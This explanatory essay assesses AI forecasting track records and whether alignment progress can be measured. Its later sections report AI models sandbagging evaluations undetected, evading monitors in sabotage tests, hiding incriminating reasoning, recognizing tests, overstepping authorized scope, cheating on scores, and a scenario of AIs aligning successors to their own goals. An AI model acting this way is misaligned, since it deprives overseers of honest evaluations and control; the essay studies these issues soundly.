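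### How badly did people underestimate benchmarks in 2022?

Short-range forecasts are easier to score. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI's best scores on several benchmarks. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but the actual score was 50.3%.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following year, as he describes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The result on MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was at the 66th. The community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

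Two questions are too few to say much about anyone's skill, so Steinhardt also checked the reasons he had written down beforehand. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that companies would also train larger models on more data. Checking a forecaster's reasons is a good way to tell skill from luck when there are few questions, but it is impossible when forecasters publish only a date.

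The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to the AI results that actually happened:

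| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Those figures overstate how wrong the forecasts were, because better language models improve all four results together. If a single cause determined all four results, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Under either assumption, the superforecasters did considerably worse than the experts.

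In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH in 2024. A Google model called Minerva had just raised the record from 7% to 50%, and Steinhardt thinks the forecasts were too low partly because the superforecasters had missed this news. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

However, the AI experts may not have understood AI much better than the superforecasters did. In the same tournament, climate experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate questions. Companies removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the climate experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the climate experts $3.50. Both groups of experts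 expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, so optimism about their own subject could explain why they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two very simple methods, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many questions suited these methods because they concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

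### The AI 2025 survey

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict what would happen in 2025, and 421 responded. The respondents weren't typical of AI researchers. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in the AI Impacts surveys, by 2030, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

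The last column in the table shows the actual change divided by the change the median respondent predicted, so a number above 1 means the median respondent underestimated the change.

| Measure | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Actual change ÷ forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
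| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

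These forecasts were far more accurate than those from 2021 and 2022. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and two strong models had not been run on it.

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which AI progressed more slowly than people expected, and the gap may be due more to faulty tests than to slow progress. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly might therefore have scored only 84%. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions were responsible, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

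The largest error was about revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even if respondents had known this and assumed that revenue would triple, at the high end of the growth rates they mentioned, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. The group expected unusually fast AI progress, but its forecasts were still much too low for revenue, the measure closest to how useful customers found AI. It also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry.

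Respondents also gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in each of four areas. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Their forecasts for these three areas have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The fourth area, persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped it from the framework during the year.

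### A miss that depends on three problems

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters seemed to make a much worse mistake. In late 2025 it predicted scores on the hardest section of *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The best model without outside tools had scored 0% on that section when the benchmark was published. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

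The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* treats this as evidence that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI. It probably is, since a model reached the panel's five-year forecast just after the panel made it. But the test had only 15 problems, according to a note at the end of the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two.

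There were so few problems that GPT-5.2's true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The best earlier models had solved one problem each, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. So the jump from 7% to 33% overstates how much AI's abilities improved. The panel also disagreed a lot, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

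Forecasters may not have learned from their mistakes between 2022 and 2025, though the AI 2025 survey suggests they did. The panel made its LiveCodeBench forecast when 2025 was nearly over. The AI 2025 respondents may have been people who already expected fast progress, which would have helped them in a period when AI improved quickly.

### Metaculus's moving date

Since January 2020, Metaculus has asked when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must pass a form of Turing test, do well on a test of language understanding and the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

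At one time the median was 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold. That date passed without a resolution. Later medians on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) were:

| Date of forecast | Median arrival | 25% to 75% range |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
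| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | |

The latest value is uncertain. Another copy of Metaculus's question list, made some time after October 2025, shows a median of 3 September 2027 and a range from September 2026 to November 2029.

The forecasters seem to have become somewhat more optimistic about AI over the year, even though their median date has moved later. In July 2025 they gave a 25% chance of arrival by the end of that year and 50% by May 2027, which implies roughly 36% by July 2026. If they had learned only that it hadn't arrived by then, removing that 36% and rescaling the rest would have moved the median to about mid-2029. Both of the newer medians are earlier than that.

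The question also depends on more than AI progress, because somebody has to run all the tests on one system, and companies have little reason to have their best model play *Montezuma's Revenge*. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the video game and the requirement for a single system. A forecaster who expects the capability this year but thinks nobody will bother to test it should give a much later date.

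Metaculus analysed its AI forecasts and says they clearly beat naive baselines. It rejects a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were close to chance, saying the claim depends on a small subset of questions. These results are encouraging, but they cover only questions that had resolved, none of which was about when AGI would arrive.

### Company leaders

Company leaders' predictions have done worse. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which Taylor grades as mostly false. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed about two-thirds of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so this prediction will almost certainly be wrong too.

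In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor counts this as false in the relevant sense. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, so Amodei was well over half a year early even about his own company. The share of code AI writes also isn't a very useful measure. In autumn 2025, when AI was already writing a large share of Anthropic's code, employees said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

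Anthropic's most important prediction is still open. In March 2025, it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on its own for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, proposes a way to score it. By the start of July 2027, AI should be able to do at least one of three things:

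- carry out essentially all AI research and development without human help;
- do nearly all the scientific research that a company's staff could do remotely, in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI clearly can't do any of these, the prediction was wrong. Redwood Research gave the prediction a 6% chance and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. At those probabilities, Anthropic's Brier penalty will be 0.25 whether or not the prediction comes true, while Redwood Research's will be less than 0.004 if it fails and 0.88 if it comes true.

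Redwood Research also compressed the story in AI 2027 to work out what progress would have to look like along the way. Research engineers would be almost three times as fast with AI by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. By then, AI would also usually complete engineering tasks that take people many months.

The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's staff reported an average coding uplift of 4x in April, which is ahead of this schedule, though they probably overestimate their uplift. OpenAI's agents are far behind the schedule on task length. In October they completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks, when the schedule called for success on engineering projects hundreds of times longer. The two companies' AIs and tasks may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

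Some of Redwood Research's forecasts were also too cautious. It expected AI to make research engineering about twice as fast by early 2027, but Kokotajlo's median estimate was already at that level in August 2026. It also predicted from METR's trend that the 50% time horizon would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours was the most METR could measure reliably.

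The open predictions by other well-known figures, all from 2025, leave more room:

| Who | Prediction | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI probably during the current US president's term | January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI that can invent new scientific theories in 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | AGI feels about a decade away | about 2035 |

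Only Altman's forecast has a fixed deadline, and even he didn't define AGI precisely. Investors also make forecasts about AGI without defining it. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) examines the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich has published every year since 2018. Its October 2026 edition predicts "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. The report does grade its own earlier predictions, and counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them were met. Of the ten predictions it made for the past year, two were right, five partly right and three wrong.

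Most of the failed predictions Taylor lists for 2025 were too optimistic. She warns that her collection has a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to be those who expect the most from AI. A list of what everybody expected would look more accurate.

### Sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, predicted in 2025 that by the end of the year no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks are hard, and include writing a book good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Taylor thinks Marcus was right, and that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

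He deserves credit for making a specific prediction with a deadline. But predicting that something very difficult won't happen within a year is usually safe, for the same reason that assuming no change did well in the 2022 tournament. Such predictions can keep coming true until shortly before the event, so their success is little help in judging whether AI will do these tasks in 2028 or 2050.

Other sceptics made riskier predictions. Lunt (2025) thought AI 2027 was "way off", so he made his own forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He predicted that by the end of 2027, people would broadly agree that large language models were reaching a plateau, and that AI wouldn't substantially speed up software projects or meaningfully improve itself. He also expected no useful humanoid robots and nothing "particularly scary". He argued that language models handle recall and step-by-step reasoning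 well but can't make the unconscious connections behind new ideas.

Most of Lunt's predictions are that something won't happen, so they can't be confirmed before the deadline, but several already look doubtful. METR thinks Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Lunt's prediction about robots looks more plausible. He criticized AI 2027 for disguising guesswork as mathematics, but admitted that his own predictions also came from intuition.

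Both sceptics and enthusiasts have done better when they expected physical things to take longer than software. Peter Wildeford, who came 14th in the AI 2025 survey, thought it very likely that a data centre with at least one gigawatt of power would be fully operational before mid-2026, but in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest had about 946 megawatts. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for eight hours by mid-2026. METR's time horizons had passed eight hours by February, if a 50% success rate is enough.

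### Why good benchmark forecasts may not mean good dates

The AI 2025 survey offers a direct test of whether people with short timelines are better at predicting AI. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made about as accurate predictions as those who expected it later. Those with later timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

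Forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree about next year's benchmark scores, because their disagreement is about how much those scores show about real work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, but his argument doesn't depend on benchmark scores rising slowly. Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster quoted by Taylor, expects AI 2027 to look roughly correct until around 2029, but doesn't expect US economic growth above 15% in any year before 2030.

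The 2022 tournament had a similar result for longer-range beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and how much risk they expected by 2100.

Armstrong and Sotala would have expected this, because people make better judgements when they get prompt feedback. Someone forecasting benchmark scores learns within a year or so how accurate the forecast was and can try again with the next model, but someone predicting when AI will surpass people doesn't get that feedback.

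Forecasts made *by* AI also show that skill doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that specialized AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier, and nobody has yet shown that today's systems have eliminated the difference. The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional forecasts too, since they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

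The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The results will show whether the people who were most accurate over two or three years are also the most accurate over eight, which nobody can yet tell from benchmark scores.

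## Can alignment progress be forecast, and is it slower than capability progress?

People can check forecasts of AI capabilities against benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue. Nobody has an equally good measure of alignment, so forecasts of it are vaguer and much harder to score. Alignment may well be improving more slowly than capabilities, but most people who say so have measured only capabilities.

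Comparing alignment progress with capability progress also requires a common scale. A capability index that rises by 15 points in a year while a safety score rises by 5 doesn't show that safety is falling behind, because a point means something different on each. A better comparison is between how well aligned AI is and how well aligned it needs to be. An assistant that ignores an instruction while drafting an email does little harm, but one that ignores an instruction while running a company's research could do a lot. Alignment could therefore improve every year and still fall further short of what is needed.

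### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, which limits their use as a measure of alignment progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one overall score, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

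| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
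| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the benchmarks in the first four rows look much like ordinary capability tests. A company could report progress on all four by training a larger model, without doing any new work on alignment. The benchmarks in the last two rows test how a model behaves rather than what it knows, and more capable models did worse on them.

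Even the Brier score can mislead in this way. Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores on a knowledge test had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20%. A company could therefore say that its new model is better at estimating its own uncertainty when the model has only become more accurate.

One remedy is to compare a model's safety score with the score its capability would predict. If a new model scores 80, its predecessor scored 70, and the trend predicted 78, only two of the ten extra points need an explanation other than capability. This correction may understate progress on safety, because greater capability prevents some accidents. A model that misunderstands fewer instructions is safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement.

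A benchmark can also reward a model for being incompetent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so the model may have looked safe partly because it couldn't do the work. On another benchmark, R-Judge, the same model mistook almost every harmless record of an agent's behaviour for an unsafe one. R-Judge is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

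The relationship between capability and safety depends on the test. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to take dangerous actions, found almost no correlation between safety and general ability (0.10).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks labeled as measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with the models' reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests. It is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

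The lack of a single index of AI safety is a serious obstacle to forecasting alignment progress, because it leaves forecasters with no trend to extend. Epoch AI can combine capability benchmarks into one index because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. A model's scores on different safety benchmarks are too inconsistent for a similar index to have a clear meaning.

Repeating a single test on successive models avoids some of these problems. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) used the same 40 scenarios to compare older and newer models from nine product families. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four. The clearest increases were for Grok (23 percentage points) and GPT (15 points). If companies were steadily getting better at alignment, violations should have fallen in more than five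 of the nine families, although 40 scenarios can't cover everything an agent does.

### What the other measures miss

Developers also count how often their models misbehave in realistic tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a test is closer to what people mean by alignment than a multiple-choice test is. But the number of flags depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor detects. If each model took 100 bad actions, and the monitor detected 80 of the older model's but only 40 of the newer model's, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour.

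OpenAI hasn't shown that this happened with Astra, but the possibility matters because the company also reported that Astra is harder to monitor. Total misbehaviour can also rise while the rate falls. If agents misbehave half as often per task but do four times as many tasks, there will be twice as many incidents, and they may be worse if the agents have more access.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. In principle, this could show whether a model that seems honest really is. But researchers can't measure their progress as a fraction of the total, because they can count the behaviours they have explained but don't know how many remain. They also don't know whether the remaining behaviours include the dangerous ones.

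Research output is easy to count, but AI is about to make the count almost meaningless as a measure of progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), AI agents wrote up 1,601 methods for making models safer, each as a short paper. Counting those papers would have shown a huge increase in progress, even though 98% of the methods for sycophancy relied on the same basic technique.

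Developers' risk ratings mostly measure how much harm a model's abilities could do, not how well aligned it is. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning its abilities could do great harm, but OpenAI described it in the same document as better aligned than Sol. A company may also decide that a model is safe enough to release because it has improved its security and monitoring or limited who can use the model. Those are good reasons to release the model, but they don't make it better aligned.

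### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027*'s alignment predictions were qualitative, so they did not affect the estimate that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. For late 2025, *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would train its model to memorize a written set of goals and rules, the Spec, and to reason about them. The company's alignment team would wonder whether the model was deeply committed to honesty or had only learned to be honest about things the tests could check. The model would often flatter people and, in a few rigged demonstrations, would hide evidence that it had failed. But in real use there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users deliberately provoked them.

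When the AI Futures Project graded these passages, it called the prediction about the Spec "an easy one" because companies were already training models this way when the scenario came out. It found one possible counterexample to the prediction about incidents, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The forecasters weren't sure whether to count it, since users had prompted some of the behaviour. They didn't grade whether the models' honesty was deep or shallow, the part that matters most for the rest of the story.

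It's hard to see how they could have graded it. By April 2027 in the story, the company has given its newest model honesty training, and it catches the model fabricating data and covering up failures less often. *AI 2027* offers two explanations, that the model has become more honest or that it has become better at lying. Either would reduce the number of incidents the company detects.

Alignment includes behaving as intended when nobody is checking, and every test is a check. A failed test can therefore show that a model is misaligned much more convincingly than a passed one can show that it is aligned. Take a company that thinks there is an even chance that its model is aligned, and assume that an aligned model would pass its honesty tests 99% of the time:

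| If a misaligned model | Chance that it passes | Company's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| can't tell when someone is testing it | 20% | 83% |
| usually recognizes tests and behaves well in them | 95% | 51% |

A good result in the second row is almost no evidence that a model is well behaved. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, describes Astra as remarkably aware of when people are evaluating it, and raises the concern that it might only be pretending to behave well. Nobody has shown that it is pretending. But as models get better at recognizing tests, good scores become weaker evidence, and developers would need better tests to remain as confident as before.

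One of AI 2027's predictions is easier to check because it is about how companies build models. Current models write out much of their reasoning in text called the chain of thought, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2027 of the scenario, the leading company adds a faster internal thought process that doesn't use text. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network several times before producing more text. The experts it cites worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo made this point to OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

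The forecast was partly right. The direction matches the story and the timing is a little early, but Astra still writes out reasoning that OpenAI monitors. The forecast is about how well people can check alignment, and a model with unreadable reasoning could still be aligned.

### Asking people when alignment will be ready

Surveys haven't shown when alignment will be solved. AI Impacts' 2023 survey described the alignment problem to AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered thought it was harder than other problems in AI. This is a useful record of opinion, but it doesn't give a date, because a problem harder than most could still take only three years if enough people worked on it.

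Metaculus has asked whether anyone will solve the "control problem" before weakly general AI arrives. Judges would have to decide whether the problem had been solved, and researchers who disagree about whether today's models are aligned would probably disagree about that too. Forecasters would also have to guess how strict the judges will be.

More people have estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but that estimate can't substitute for a forecast of alignment because it also depends on whether superhuman AI arrives, how people use it, and whether governments intervene. Someone who thinks alignment is very difficult could still give a low risk of extinction if they expect AI to progress slowly.

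Scoring forecasts would require a narrower question, such as whether an outside evaluator will find fewer than ten serious unauthorized actions in 100,000 agent tasks by a certain date. The evaluator would use a fixed set of tasks and a monitor of known accuracy. Forecasters could then learn from their mistakes, as they have with benchmarks. The answer still wouldn't show whether an AI able to take over AI research would be aligned, because that AI might behave differently from the models tested.

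Lifland and colleagues' statement that companies are not on track to align such an AI is a judgement of this broader kind. They offer none of the trends, competing models and published parameters that support their dates for capabilities, so although they may be right, a critic has much less to examine.

### The evidence from 2026

Some of the best recent news comes from a study by Chen and colleagues in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, jailbreaks (in which users get round a model's restrictions) and reward hacking (in which a model exploits the way its work is scored). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for a training method that would fix it in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then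 tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

The researchers measured what share of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method therefore got no credit if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

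The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

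The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with people isn't fair. The humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Because the scores are noisy, picking the highest also makes the winning method look somewhat better than it is.

The ten-out-of-ten result is also less surprising than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures with good public benchmarks and models with plenty of room to improve on them. The target models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The fixes also lowered scores on an instruction-following test in all ten cases, by around 10 to 12 points in five of them. Drops of that size were within the margin of error, so the fixes still passed the check on general abilities.

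A smaller experiment came closer to the situation that matters, in which an AI has to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it produced a training set of only about 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same automated audit that measured the result, while Anthropic's normal training presumably had broader aims. So although the experiment shows that an AI can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, 60 hours of such work might not replace a company's whole process.

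OpenAI's results with Astra in September were mixed. Besides the drop in flags, OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope and respecting security boundaries, and less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. But Astra also had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

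Those findings come largely from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI saw no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Even so, the model was becoming somewhat harder to check while its visible behaviour improved. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra*, rejects broad claims about alignment based on everyday tasks like these, and criticizes Anthropic for making similar claims. The objection is reasonable, because people worry most about unusual situations in which a powerful model has something to gain by misbehaving.

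Later in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the new model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, which was one of the things the previous Astra had been better at. Alignment had apparently got worse in a single update. But OpenAI found the problem in testing and acted on it, which also suggests that at least some alignment failures are still easy enough to detect.

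Testing models one at a time could miss other failures. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. The summer's security incidents had already shown OpenAI how badly a large group of agents could behave. If companies increasingly use AI in teams, alignment scores for individual models could keep improving while the systems people rely on become less aligned.

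On this evidence, companies are getting better at fixing failures they can measure, though with setbacks. It is far less clear whether they are getting better at finding failures they can't measure. This is much less of a problem in capability research, because there is no reason to expect a model to hide that it can't do a task, and the failure is usually obvious.

### Do AI research assistants help alignment as much?

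The forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research greatly, so alignment's readiness depends heavily on whether alignment research speeds up too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises this question. If AI makes alignment and capabilities research both five times as fast, alignment stays in the same position relative to capabilities, but people have less time to react. If AI speeds up capabilities research more, alignment falls behind.

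AI labour could well help both alignment and capability research. Much alignment research consists of writing code, training models and analysing results, which AI already does well. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an AI researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Giving the AI agents a human's idea to start from didn't affect their performance. The experiments were also small, whereas a shortage of computing power often holds back capability research. For work of this sort, more AI labour might speed up alignment more than capabilities.

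The main counterargument, which Chen and colleagues themselves raise, is that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. A more serious failure might appear only after an agent has worked on its own for several days, and then only occasionally, so researchers would need many long runs to check whether they had fixed it. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study.

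A simple calculation shows how much slow checking could matter. Assume that AI does part of the work 20 times as fast and the rest still takes as long as before. If that slow part is 10% of capability research and 40% of alignment research, the overall speedups are

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/20) ≈ 6.9 for capabilities, and 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/20) ≈ 2.3 for alignment.

A capability problem and an alignment problem that would each have taken people six years would now take about 10 months and 2.6 years, respectively. Alignment research would be much faster than before but would still finish well after the capability it was meant for. The 10% and 40% are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real shares. If checking were the slow part of both kinds of research, the difference would disappear.

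Automated researchers may also be dishonest. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had only rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and none of the cheating affected the methods they reported. But a benchmark and a separate monitor made this cheating fairly easy to catch. On a question without a clear right answer, people would have to judge the agents' arguments and could miss errors or deliberate sabotage.

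AI 2027 describes an extreme version of this worry. A day's work by the AI takes people several days to check, so the company uses an older AI to help supervise it. In the ending where the company keeps racing, Lifland explained to AXRP, the AIs succeed in aligning the next generation, but to their own goals. The automated alignment research works in a technical sense but leaves people worse off. The order of events therefore matters, because AI assistants are most useful for alignment if people can already trust them, and companies may not know whether they can.

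Companies also decide how much AI labour to assign to alignment and how much to capabilities. Even if AI were equally good at both kinds of research, a company that assigned ten times as many agents to capabilities would probably make faster progress there. Forecasting alignment progress therefore requires predicting companies' priorities as well as the difficulty of the research.

### Which date comes first?

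In an invented example, a forecaster predicts when superhuman AI will arrive and when alignment methods adequate for it will be ready. The date for superhuman AI has a mean of 2029 and a standard deviation of 3 years. The date for adequate alignment has a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 5 years, because the forecaster is less sure about it. Both dates are normally distributed and independent of each other.

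The gap between the dates then also has a normal distribution. Its average is 3 years and its standard deviation is √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8 years. Alignment comes first when the gap is negative:

P(alignment first) = Φ(−3/5.83) ≈ 30%

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

If the forecaster moves superhuman AI two years earlier, to 2027, and doesn't change the alignment forecast, the average gap becomes 5 years and the probability falls to about 20%. The outlook can therefore get worse without any news about alignment. But the reason AI is coming sooner matters, because it may also affect alignment. If AI research assistants are the reason, and they also bring alignment forward by one year, the gap is 4 years and the probability is 25%.

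The dates are unlikely to be independent in any case. With a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the gap is √(3² + 5² − 2 × ρ × 3 × 5), which gives these chances that alignment comes first:

| Correlation between the dates | AI in 2029 on average | AI in 2027 on average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | 24% |
| 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% |
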